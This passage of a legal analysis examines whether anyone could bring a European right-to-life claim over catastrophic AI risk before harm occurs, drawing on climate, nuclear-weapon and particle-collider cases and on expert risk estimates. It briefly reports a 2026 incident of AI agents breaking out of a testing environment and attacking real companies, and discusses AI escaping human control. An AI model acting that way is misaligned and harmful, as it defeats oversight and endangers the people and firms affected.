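# Who could be a victim of catastrophic AI risk before any harm occurs

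## What must a person show to bring a right-to-life claim before anyone is harmed?

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty between 46 European states. It lets a person take one of those states to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg for breaching certain basic rights. Article 2 protects the right to life. Since the late 1990s the Court has held that a state can breach Article 2 without killing anyone, by failing to take reasonable steps against a danger from another source, such as a violent husband or a badly run rubbish tip. Lawyers call the duty to take such steps a positive obligation, and some now argue that it extends to catastrophic AI risk, the risk that an AI system, or a person using one, causes deaths on a very large scale.

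A claimant who wants the Court to enforce that duty must be able to claim to be a victim of its breach under Article 34 of the Convention. Most right-to-life cases meet this requirement easily because somebody has died and the relatives bring the case. A pre-harm claim, brought while the feared harm is still only a risk, has no death to rely on. Waiting for the harm to happen would not help with extinction-level risk, the most extreme form of catastrophic AI risk, because everyone or nearly everyone would die together, leaving no relatives to bring a case and no court to hear it.

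### The duty to protect life

Article 2 opens with the words "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of the case law by the Court's staff that does not bind the judges, divides the positive obligation into two parts. A state must have a regulatory framework that protects life, and it must take "preventive operational measures" when a particular threat calls for them. Both parts cover any activity that may put life at stake, whether public or private, which matters here because private companies build most AI systems. Neither part guarantees absolute security.

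The usual test for the operational part comes from *Osman v the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher who had become fixated on a pupil shot the boy and killed the boy's father. The family argued that the police had had enough warning to stop him. They lost, but the Court's test has governed such cases ever since. A claimant must show that the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals", and that they failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have averted it. The Court kept the test narrow to avoid putting an impossible burden on police forces, which have limited resources and cannot predict what people will do. In *Kurt v Austria* (2021) the Court added that the authorities must assess the risk properly, and that judges should look at what the authorities knew then, not at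 what emerged later.

Catastrophic AI risk fits this formula badly, since no one can say which individuals are in danger. The Court has relaxed the need to identify them in some cases and spoken of a duty to protect society in general, for instance against prisoners on leave or in a mass hostage-taking. *Kotilainen and Others v Finland* (2020) may be the most useful of these cases for an AI claimant. The police had not taken a gun away from a student whose internet posts cast doubt on his fitness to own one, although the posts contained no specific threat. He later killed people at a school. The Court reasoned that because firearms carry a high inherent risk to life, the state had to run a rigorous system of safeguards around them. One could say much the same of an AI model able to help an amateur make a pathogen. But in all of these cases, people had already died by the time anyone complained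 to the Court.

The AI argument seems to fit better under the duty to have a regulatory framework. The leading recent treatment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), a climate case brought by an association of older Swiss women and four individual women. Evelyne Schmid and Véronique Boillet, law professors at Lausanne who intervened in the case, distinguished the two parts of the positive obligation by the kind of danger each covers. The operational part covers specific threats, while the framework part also covers danger that has no single source or moment. The Court repeated that a state's rules must suit the activity and its level of risk, and must govern its licensing, operation, security and supervision. A state with no rules for the most powerful AI models might therefore be in breach even though nobody can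 identify a particular person endangered by the lack of rules.

### The argument that states must regulate AI

Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) that international law already obliges states to act against the threat of human extinction by AI.

Druzin and colleagues start from scientific uncertainty about the risk. Scientists disagree on the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, but they generally accept that it is above zero, and the harm would be total and irreversible. International environmental law addresses such situations through the precautionary principle, best known from the Rio Declaration of 1992. It holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protective measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that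 this is now a general principle of international law, not only of environmental law, and so applies to AI. This is probably the weakest step in their argument, and they cite the authorities against it themselves. Arie Trouwborst, for example, wrote in 2007 that the principle does not extend beyond the environment in general international law. On a milder reading, the principle also permits states to regulate under uncertainty but does not require them to.

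They then apply precaution to the right to life. The threat need not come from a human being, since the Court has applied Article 2 to natural disasters. It can also cross borders, because the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for serious environmental damage abroad that originates on their territory. They regard *Osman*, which requires a real and immediate risk, as a restrictive standard for police cases, and they argue that the law has since moved beyond it. Their best evidence comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In a 2019 general comment, the Committee wrote that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and can be in breach even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), it considered threats to islanders' lives from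 sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away.

Druzin and colleagues cite European Court of Human Rights cases on "dangerous activities", including a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes. The waste site exploded and the reservoir flooded the neighbourhood before the applicants went to court. The cases therefore establish that a duty existed before the harm, but the argument also needs someone to be able to enforce it at that point. *Billy* offers only limited support too, because the Committee went on to find no violation of the right to life.

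The duty would require a state to keep assessing the risk and to put a legislative and administrative framework in place to deal with it. The three authors leave the design of that framework to others. They spend more time on the objection, which they take from John McGinnis among others, that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk speculative, so regulating now would do more harm than good. They reply that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate, and thinks a large margin of safety is sensible there. That is a fair answer on policy, but it doesn't show that states are legally obliged to take the precaution.

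Druzin and colleagues discuss enforcement only briefly. They point out that human rights law already has tribunals with the power to hear complaints, and that climate campaigners have shown how to use them, so "concerned actors" could do the same with AI. They don't say which actors, and their discussion of human rights law contains nothing on victim status or on standing, the general term for being entitled to bring a claim. Being concerned is not enough to bring a claim before the European Court of Human Rights. They write that once lawyers can establish the obligation, the basic legal framework for dealing with the threat would be in place, but a good part of that framework is missing without a claimant.

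### Three questions that are easily confused

Much of the difficulty in this area comes from running together three separate questions:

1. Does the state have a duty to act against this kind of danger?
2. Is the danger serious and close enough to bring that duty into play?
3. May this particular person complain that the state has failed in it?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden write mainly about whether the duty exists, and partly about how certain the danger has to be. A claimant could win on both points and still have the case thrown out. This happened to the four women in the Swiss case, whom the Court refused to treat as victims. The Court let the association's complaint proceed and found against Switzerland by sixteen votes to one (European Court of Human Rights press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, 2024).

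The European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. It called it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failings had life-threatening consequences of the kind that would trigger Article 2, the right to life. The Court found no need to decide that question and examined the association's complaint under Article 8 alone. It added that the principles under the two articles are largely the same, but anyone who cites the judgment in a right-to-life claim about AI is still relying on a case that left the Article 2 question undecided.

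The judgment helps an AI claimant more in showing that the duty exists. Switzerland had argued that it causes only a small share of the world's emissions. The Court answered that a state cannot escape its own responsibility by pointing to other states, and that nobody has to prove the harm would not have happened "but for" the government's failure. It is enough that reasonable measures would have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". A European government will surely argue that the leading AI companies are mostly American, and a claimant could use this passage in reply. The reply would be incomplete, because the Court was relying on climate treaties that give each state a share of the work, and there is no equivalent for catastrophic AI risk.

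In practice the three questions overlap. The Court sometimes decides victim status as a preliminary matter, sometimes together with whether the relevant article applies, and sometimes only when it considers the substance of the complaint. In the Swiss case it set out the rules on victims and on Article 2 separately, then linked them.

### How close must the threat to life be?

Article 2 can apply even when nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has examined complaints from people who survived an attack or a disaster, and from people who had not yet been harmed. One family complained that the authorities had excluded them from a witness protection programme. In another case, a man had tried to break down the applicant's door with an axe while threatening to kill him. In both cases, though, the threat came from identifiable people, and the applicants knew they were the targets.

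In the Swiss climate case, the European Court of Human Rights set a threshold for dangers that come from no particular person. There must be a "real and imminent" risk to life, as Article 2 does not protect the population "in abstracto" from every possible harm of climate change. The Court took "real" to mean that the threat is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and "imminent" to involve closeness in space and time. It then softened the test slightly. Because the effects of climate change may become inevitable and irreversible, the Court said, the whole test may be read as referring to "a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life", with "an element of material and temporal proximity" between the threat and the harm the applicant complains of.

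The requirement that a threat be "sufficiently ascertainable" is likely the hardest for an AI claimant to meet. In the climate case, the Court had reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change linking heat to deaths, and no government in the case disputed them. The requirement of "an element of" proximity is more promising, since it seems to require less than imminence in the everyday sense. The Court softened the test because some harms cannot be undone once they arrive, and that reason applies to extinction-level risk at least as well as to warming.

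A danger that spreads over a whole region can meet the threshold. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy* (2025), about the large-scale illegal dumping and burning of waste, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that residents faced a real and imminent risk to life because they had lived for a long time in municipalities that the authorities had officially identified as polluted. The judgment in the Swiss case refers to a threat "to life", but the staff who prepared the Court's guide paraphrase this as a threat to the life of "a specific applicant", a small difference that could matter. Their version isn't binding, but it suggests how Strasbourg lawyers are likely to read the test. Under that reading, the second question also raises the third.

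### Who counts as a victim

The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim brought in the public interest by someone who is not personally affected. A person cannot apply to the European Court of Human Rights just because a law or policy seems to conflict with the Convention. The Court's *Article 34 Potential victims* (2026), another non-binding staff summary, sorts the people who can apply into three groups. Direct victims are people directly affected by the alleged violation. Indirect victims are affected through somebody else, typically as next of kin of a person who has died. Potential victims, the group that matters for a pre-harm claim, come in two types.

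One type of potential victim claims that a general measure already affects them, even though no official has applied it to them. Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man in Northern Ireland, could challenge the law against homosexual acts without being prosecuted, because he had to either obey the law or risk prosecution. A person can also qualify by belonging to a class of people who risk being directly affected by legislation. On this basis, the Court has let people challenge secret surveillance even though they could not prove they were under it.

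Applicants of the other type say that a violation may affect them in the future. The Court is much stricter with them because it is supposed to examine violations after they have occurred, and it makes exceptions only in "highly exceptional circumstances". An applicant must bring "reasonable and convincing evidence" that he or she is personally likely to suffer a violation; suspicion or conjecture is not enough. The standard example of a successful claim is *Soering v the United Kingdom* (1989), in which the authorities had already ordered the applicant's extradition and only had to carry it out before he faced the ill-treatment he feared.

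In *A.M. and Others v Poland* (2023), the Court rejected claims from women who relied on belonging to a large group. They challenged a judgment that restricted access to abortion, on the ground that they were of child-bearing age and the ruling could affect any of them. Some said they had medical conditions that raised the risk of foetal malformation, but they sent no medical evidence. The Court found the consequences for the applicants too remote and abstract. They had not shown that the ruling would affect them, though the Court did not deny that it would affect some women.

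Someone bringing a claim about AI risk would much prefer to be the first type of potential victim, a person whom the situation already affects as a member of a class. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this basis for claims about climate change. The judges wrote that a class of people with a legitimate interest in seeing the risk disappear "could cover virtually anybody", and so would not limit who could claim. They would probably reason the same way about AI.

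A person who complains of missing regulation could argue that the strict rule doesn't apply, because it concerns future violations and the failure to regulate is happening now, even if the deaths are still in the future. This is a decent argument, and it fits the way the Court treated the family whom the authorities had left out of witness protection. But the four Swiss women were also complaining of an existing failure to act, and the Court still applied the strict rule to the future risk they faced.

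### The high-intensity test

The Court devised a special test for individuals who complain about climate change, in place of the class-of-people approach. An individual must meet two requirements. The first is "a high intensity of exposure to the adverse effects of climate change", which means that "the level and severity of (the risk of) adverse consequences" for that person "must be significant". The second is "a pressing need to ensure the applicant's individual protection", which must arise from "the absence or inadequacy of any reasonable measures to reduce harm".

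The European Court of Human Rights described the threshold as "especially high". In applying it, the judges consider local conditions, the person's own vulnerabilities, how probable and distant the harm is, how large and long-lasting it would be, and whether the risk is localised or general. The judges included the words "(the risk of)" in the first limb, which allows for claims by people who have not yet suffered any harm.

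The judges acknowledged that their test was a compromise. They feared that a broad definition of "victim" would let anyone use the courts to change general climate policy, which is a job for parliaments. With too narrow a definition, even obvious government failures might affect people's rights without any court being able to hear the case. The judges reduced this second problem by letting associations claim on behalf of others under separate criteria, without having to show that any member would pass the high-intensity test.

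The test covers only climate complaints, and the Court does not have to use it for AI, but the reasons behind it apply fairly well there too. The judges wanted a special approach because the complaint concerned gaps in general legislation, the number of people at risk was indefinite, and any ruling would have effects far beyond the applicants. A complaint about unregulated AI has all of these features. If the Court declined to extend the test, the claimant would have to meet the older rule about future violations, which is no easier to satisfy.

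### National courts and the UN route

Under Article 35 of the Convention, a claimant must exhaust domestic remedies before applying to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. This means taking the complaint as far as it will go in the national courts, then applying within four months of the final decision. National rules on standing are sometimes more generous than Article 34, but in the United Kingdom the Human Rights Act 1998 allows a person to rely on Convention rights in court only if they would count as a victim under Article 34.

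A person can also complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. Under a similar rule, it considers complaints only from individuals who claim to be victims themselves and who have exhausted domestic remedies. Intervening in the European Court of Human Rights, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights concluded from international and national case law that the risk to the alleged victim has to be "more than a theoretical possibility", but that a person can be individually affected even when the risk affects a large part of the population. That is a more favourable starting point for applicants than the European Court's especially high threshold. However, the Committee's complaints procedure has limited practical use because the United States, China and the United Kingdom have not accepted it.

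No right-to-life application against a state over catastrophic AI risk has come to light. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the European Court of Human Rights can take a long time to publish anything about an application. The lack of known applications is consistent with what Druzin and colleagues wrote in 2025, that the human rights system had yet to grapple with AI as an existential risk. The known lawsuits over catastrophic AI risk are American cases against companies. They can show how judges react to a claimant who fears a future catastrophe, but rulings in them don't settle what a state owes under the right to life.

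Five kinds of claimant seem worth testing against these rules. The broadest is any member of the general public, who shares the risk with everyone else. Some people can point to greater exposure to a biological or cyber attack mounted with AI, because of their health, their work or the services they depend on. Workers at AI laboratories are physically and professionally close to the systems, and may know things about them that outsiders don't. People who live near data centres have the geographical proximity that the Court has relied on in pollution cases, though perhaps not to the relevant danger. An AI safety association would not need to be a victim itself if the Court let it claim on behalf of people at risk.

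## Can a claimant prove a catastrophe that has never happened?

All five kinds of claimant would have to show that the danger is real before a court considered their individual circumstances. People who live beside a badly run rubbish tip can point to other tips that have exploded, but no AI system has yet caused deaths on a very large scale, and human extinction could not have a precedent.

People have gone to court to stop disasters that had never happened, mainly a war between nuclear powers and the destruction of the Earth by a particle accelerator. The best-known claims all failed, but for different reasons, and a claimant in an AI case could answer some of them better than others.

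### Nuclear weapons

In July 1983 the Canadian government agreed to let the United States test cruise missiles in Canada. Operation Dismantle, a disarmament group, and other civil society groups asked a court to declare that the decision violated section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects life, liberty and security of the person. They argued that the tests made nuclear war more likely. According to *Operation Dismantle, Inc. et al. v. Her Majesty The Queen*, a comment in the University of New Brunswick's law journal, they relied on the public's right to life and security, not on anything that set them apart from other Canadians.

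The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the claim in May 1985, before any trial of the evidence. *Operation Dismantle at the Olympics* (2012), on the constitutional law blog Double Aspect, recounts that the judges had no doubt that the Charter binds the cabinet, and thought courts could check even a foreign policy decision against it. But the groups lost on causation. Chief Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the majority, called the link between the missile tests and the feared harm "too uncertain, speculative and hypothetical to sustain a cause of action". To find that the tests would lead to nuclear war, a judge would have had to predict how foreign governments would react, and no evidence could settle that. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen* (2010) adds that the majority thought the tests might just as easily deter a war as help to cause one.

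Dickson accepted that a court can act before harm occurs, provided there is a recognisable threat to a legal interest. Justice Bertha Wilson agreed that the claim should fail, but she would have rejected it even if the groups had proved that the tests raised the risk of war. She thought that section 7 was mainly about government action that bears directly on individuals, and that it presumably did not cover defence policy that raises a risk for everybody.

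A European government could use Dickson's reasoning against an AI claimant almost unchanged. It might argue that restricting AI companies at home would move the work to countries with weaker rules, and that nobody can predict whether the danger would then rise or fall. The claimant would reply with the "real prospect" standard from the Swiss climate judgment, but would be assuming that the measures would reduce the risk rather than increase it.

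A few years after the Canadian case, 6,588 Dutch citizens took a similar complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee. The Netherlands had agreed in 1984 to station 48 cruise missiles near Woensdrecht if arms talks between the superpowers failed. Builders finished converting the air base in 1987, but the missiles never arrived, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed a disarmament treaty that December. The citizens argued that the base had made them a target in the meantime. The Committee itself had written in 1984 that nuclear weapons were among the greatest threats to the right to life, which strongly supported the citizens' claim that the danger was serious.

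In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee found that none of the citizens who had complained about missiles qualified as a victim. It rejected the Dutch government's argument that so many applicants amounted to an *actio popularis*, a complaint brought on behalf of the public. Any number of people may complain, as long as each one personally faces an "existing or imminent violation" of the right to life. The Committee gave almost no reasons for finding that these applicants did not. It did not discuss their lawyer's offer of statements about how the missiles had affected them individually, or explain whether the threat was too unlikely, too distant or too widely shared. The decision is therefore good authority for a strict test, but it gives little guidance on what would meet it.

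In 2005, more than 2,000 Dutch citizens brought another complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, this time about their government's position that using nuclear weapons could sometimes be lawful. The Dutch courts had already turned them away because they saw no realistic threat that anyone would use the weapons. In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the Committee repeated its test from the missile case and dismissed the complaint in one paragraph. It also noted that the European Court of Human Rights had declared a similar complaint inadmissible in 2002 because it disclosed no appearance of a violation. That decision may be the closest the European Court has come to ruling on a claim about mass death before any harm occurred, and a government would probably cite it against someone bringing a claim over AI risk.

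### The Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the Swiss-French border. Beams of particles collide in it at close to the speed of light. A few people, some with scientific training, feared that the collisions could produce something that would consume the planet.

Two of them, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. The court's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) lists their three theories. The collider might start a reaction that turned the Earth into a single lump of "strange" matter, create a small black hole into which the Earth would fall, or set off a runaway reaction through a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle. CERN's own safety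 group had reviewed the collisions and found no basis for any concern.

Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September without needing to decide whether black holes were likely. She held that American courts had no jurisdiction over the collider, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported. The only promising legal basis was a statute that requires an environmental study before any "major federal action". The United States government said it had paid $531 million towards the collider, less than a tenth of the cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. Wagner and Sancho had also invoked the precautionary principle, but Gillmor rejected that part at the hearing because the European documents they relied on were not part of American law. Druzin and colleagues need the principle to be part of general international law, and a court that disagrees can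 reject a claim based on it, as Gillmor did.

Wagner appealed. The Ninth Circuit's decision, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), runs three pages and sets no precedent, but it did address the danger. A claimant in an American federal court must show a "credible threat of harm", and the judges found that Wagner had alleged only potential bad consequences. They added that he would also have failed on causation. The United States didn't control CERN, and CERN was not properly before the court, so no order from the judges could have stopped the collider.

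According to Ashley Tan, an editor of a technology law review at the University of Michigan, the American government had also argued in the district court that the injury wasn't personal to Sancho, since the collider could affect him only by destroying the whole world. A group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, made a similar point on appeal, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief. The appeal judges did not address the argument because they had already decided that there was no credible threat to anyone.

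Other opponents, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, went to the European Court of Human Rights shortly before the launch. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the Court had rejected their complaint but had yet to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. According to a Science 2.0 blog post, *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, the Court had refused only an emergency order to halt the machine, and gave no reasons. No published decision on the right-to-life complaint has been found, so it's unclear whether the Court considered the probability of the disaster or the applicants' claim to be victims.

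### Does a bigger harm need less proof?

Claimants who fear the end of the world can argue that even a tiny chance of unlimited harm is too much. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), had to answer this argument in another collider case.

The claimant was a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN. She wanted the German government to press for the collider's energy to be capped at a level that older accelerators had already reached safely. She said that, at worst, the planet had less than five years left. She relied on the right to life in the German constitution, which carries a positive obligation much like the one under Article 2. She mainly argued that the government had to act until someone disproved the danger by experiment.

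The judges accepted much of the argument from size. The greater the potential harm to life, they wrote, the less probable it has to be before the state must protect people from it. When many lives are at stake, an early sign of danger can be enough. Current science must have practically ruled out any consequences of apocalyptic scale from a scientific project. The state must also take suitable precautions against a catastrophe that scientists are seriously discussing or that experts cannot completely exclude. If the state is taking part in the dangerous activity, it must stop doing so.

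She still lost, because the court required an account of how the harm might come about, however large it was. A claimant must first show that there is a danger at all. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. The precaution is worth taking if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. As *H* grows, *C*/*H* shrinks towards zero, so a claimant who may choose any *H* would have to prove almost nothing about *p*. The judges saw that anyone could then stop any piece of research by predicting a terrible enough result, and officials would be unable to tell a warning worth investigating from an unfounded one.

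Her account fell far short of what they required. Reasonable doubts about established physics have to address the counterarguments at a proper technical level. She relied partly on notions, such as an "atto-quasar", that she herself said nobody had published or even outlined. Other parts of her account described a chain of events that nobody could check independently. Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that their models had not been refuted, while most of their colleagues thought the assumptions behind those models impossible.

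The claimant failed because she did not give a coherent, checkable explanation of how the atom-smasher could end the world. She did not have to prove that it would, or even that it probably would, so the headline of a news report on the ruling, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), overstates what she had to show.

The judges never objected that she was one of several billion people in the same position. The ruling came from a small chamber applying German constitutional law, and it doesn't bind Strasbourg. But it treats the problem more carefully than the other cases described here, and it sets two conditions that an AI claimant could try to meet. The claimant must describe a mechanism and show that serious experts can't rule it out.

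### The evidence available in late 2026

A claimant in an AI case would start with the developers' own statements, as several American nonprofits did when they sued five AI companies in California in late 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes the suit, which quotes the companies' executives. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI development leads to disastrous outcomes at 25%. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He immediately added that there would be great companies in the meantime, so a defendant would argue that he was joking.

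Amodei's figure is the more useful of the two, but it's easy to misuse. It refers to the chance of things going very badly, a much wider category than extinction that could include outcomes in which few people die. A lawyer who presented it as a one-in-four chance of human extinction would be misstating it.

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making its models behave as intended, was more specific. In a social media post quoted in an article on the legal news site Mondaq, he wrote that he and others believe AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". His estimate specifies both the harm and a time frame, which most such estimates don't. CBS News reported the figure as 10%, without the time frame. That omission matters to a claimant because a court will want to know when the harm is likely to occur.

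Surveys of researchers show that the concern extends well beyond two companies. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They add that "these respondents" put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher, but their footnote also cites a separate survey by the research group AI Impacts. About half the researchers in that survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction, while the median answer was 5%. AI Impacts found the same median when it repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023. Many of the people it contacted did not respond, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest. All of these respondents answered before today's models existed, so both sides could call the figures out of date.

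The claimant would also want to cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of some thirty governments. For a court, it is AI's closest equivalent to the climate panel reports that helped the Swiss women's association. No government disputed those reports, but Bengio's group treats loss of control over AI as a possibility on which experts disagree, and a government lawyer would quote that disagreement.

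Forecasters and AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Hubinger's figure is more than 25 times the superforecasters' median, over a much shorter period. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Bengio, has dismissed the fear of an AI takeover for years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of this kind are too unreliable for governments to base policy on. They pointed out that there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory for calculating the odds, so any estimate is a personal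 guess.

### What is an expert's guess worth?

Judges sometimes act on low probabilities. In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that a psychiatric patient who killed herself while on home leave had faced a real and immediate risk under Article 2. The expert evidence put the risk at about 5% when she left the hospital, rising to 20% within two days. The estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe might therefore be high enough. But the psychiatrists who made the estimates in *Rabone* had seen many comparable patients, and the hospital knew whose life was in danger.

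American courts have accepted far smaller probabilities when there was a method behind them. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting chemical. The added lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 per person, which meant two to four extra cases among the group's nearly half a million members. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court refused to let an organisation sue on the statistical likelihood that some of its members would be affected. The law professor Bradford Mank (2011) writes that his view of how *Summers* affected the 2006 ruling had changed somewhat. He had argued that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test than a ban on probabilities.

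Nobody can produce an AI equivalent of the skin cancer estimate. That estimate rested on measurements of how radiation affects skin, and other scientists could check it. When Amodei says 25% and Hubinger says more than 10%, there is no calculation for an opposing expert to examine. Averaging hundreds of such answers in a survey shows how worried the profession is, but doesn't measure the risk. Courts would probably admit these figures but give them little weight as proof of how likely a catastrophe is. The European Court of Human Rights has no formal rules excluding such figures, but they would be unlikely to meet its standard of "reasonable and convincing evidence".

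The value of the executives' statements as evidence also depends on who the defendant is. In the Californian suit, the claimants can use them as admissions by the companies they are suing. In a human rights claim, the defendant is a state, so Amodei's statements are not admissions by the defendant. A government can plausibly argue that people selling a technology have reasons to exaggerate its power, and that they would stop building it if they really expected disaster.

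The statements are more valuable as evidence of what the state knew, which matters under the *Osman* test. No European government could now claim to be unaware of warnings that AI developers have repeated in public for years. Some governments have acknowledged the risk themselves. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Druzin and colleagues record. A claimant suing the United Kingdom could cite that speech. In the collider case, by contrast, the German government maintained that science had excluded the danger.

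### Is AI risk different from the collider?

The physicists who built and studied the collider said it was safe, but some of the people building AI say their own work might kill everyone. An AI case would have prominent scientists on both sides, whereas the German claimant had the support of only a few dissenters from the profession. If a court applied the German test literally and asked whether experts could practically rule out an apocalyptic result, the government would struggle to say yes.

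The mechanism is harder to prove. On some accounts of how AI could cause extinction, a system far more intelligent than people would find a way to kill them that they can't foresee. This may well be true, but a claimant who relied on it would be offering something close to what the German judges refused to accept, a chain of events that nobody can check independently.

A claimant would do better with a more modest account of the danger. The German judges distinguished the collider from two earlier cases about nuclear power, in which nobody disputed that the reactors held deadly radioactivity and the parties argued about whether engineers could contain it. Parts of catastrophic AI risk resemble those reactors. In a documented incident in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked real companies, and laboratories test their models for the ability to help make biological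 weapons. The parties would argue about how large the danger is and whether safeguards hold, and experts can give evidence on both. The claimant's case would be narrower, though, because evidence that a model could help somebody start an epidemic doesn't establish that everyone will die, and evidence about today's agents doesn't establish what a much more capable system would do.

Causation seems easier to show than it was in the Hawaii case, at least in some countries. The American judges noted that the United States had no control over CERN. A state controls what it permits on its own territory, so a claim against it over an AI laboratory based there would not fail for that reason. A claim against a state with no such laboratory would face the same difficulty as the Hawaii case, because the most dangerous models may come from companies that its parliament can't regulate effectively.

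A claimant would also have to overcome courts' deference to governments on scientific questions. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the executive should weigh scientific disputes. Judges intervene only if the state has taken no protective measures, or measures that are plainly unsuitable or wholly inadequate. Extensive expert evidence that extinction is 10% likely might therefore fail against a government that had examined the question and reasonably concluded otherwise.

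But the same judges said that officials must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and carry out a proper risk analysis, and that their responsibility increases when the science is uncertain. This suggests that a claimant could instead argue that the state has never properly assessed the danger, which *Kurt v Austria* requires it to do. That claim would not depend on persuading a court of any particular number.

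How well this argument would work depends on the country. The United Kingdom's lawyers would point to its public institute that tests advanced models. The claimant would reply that companies take part by choice. Mondaq reports that Anthropic recently decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release. The claimant could criticize an assessment that the developer can decline, but may find it difficult to call it wholly inadequate.

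### How soon must the danger be?

A risk can be "immediate" under *Osman*, or have the "proximity" required by the Swiss climate judgment, even if death is not days away. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), experts warned of an explosion at a waste site about two years before it happened, and the European Court of Human Rights still found that the authorities had known of a real and immediate risk. Methane was already collecting under the rubbish and could have exploded at any time.

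Whether AI is comparable depends on which danger the claimant alleges. If the complaint is about models that companies are running now, the danger is present even though nobody knows when, or if, it will lead to deaths. But many of the worst scenarios involve systems that nobody has built. The legislative analysis of a Californian AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, referred to harm from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A government would argue that a risk from a machine that doesn't exist can't be immediate. The Netherlands made this argument about missiles that never arrived. The UN Human Rights Committee also considered the preparations for the missiles, but still found no imminent violation.

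Timing is a problem for the claimant, as Hubinger's estimate shows. A 10% chance over ten years is roughly 1% a year if spread evenly. In the climate cases, the harm was partly distant but already on its way, and scientists could say roughly how it would grow. An AI catastrophe might come in three years or never. Many estimates give no date, and a court could easily regard the danger as remote when an estimate runs to 2100.

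The claimant's best argument is probably that a court should consider how soon protection will become impossible, rather than how soon people will die. The Strasbourg judges relaxed their climate test with irreversible harm in mind. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, a state's last chance to act would have come before the system was built or released, possibly long before anyone died. The argument is a natural extension of the climate reasoning, but no court appears to have applied that reasoning to a technology whose danger is itself disputed.

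Litigation also takes time. The Dutch missile claimants got their first ruling in May 1986 and their last, from the UN Human Rights Committee, in April 1993. An AI claim that took as long would last most of Hubinger's decade. The Bundesverfassungsgericht let the German collider claimant bring her case without waiting for a full trial in the lower courts, because the collider would have reached the energy she feared before the trial ended, and if she was right her loss would have been irreversible. An AI claimant would need the Strasbourg court to be as flexible about its rule that claimants must try domestic remedies first.

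## Can any member of the public claim?

Suppose a court accepts that the danger from AI is real and close enough to matter. The broadest category of possible victims is people whose only connection with that danger is being alive. They don't work with AI, have no relevant illness and don't live anywhere especially exposed. If they could claim successfully, there would be little reason to look for people with a stronger case.

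The closest example so far is a lawsuit that a Hawaii resident brought in 2025 against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The judge explained why an ordinary resident couldn't bring the case, and the European Court of Human Rights has rejected claims for partly similar reasons.

### A resident of Hawaii sues OpenAI

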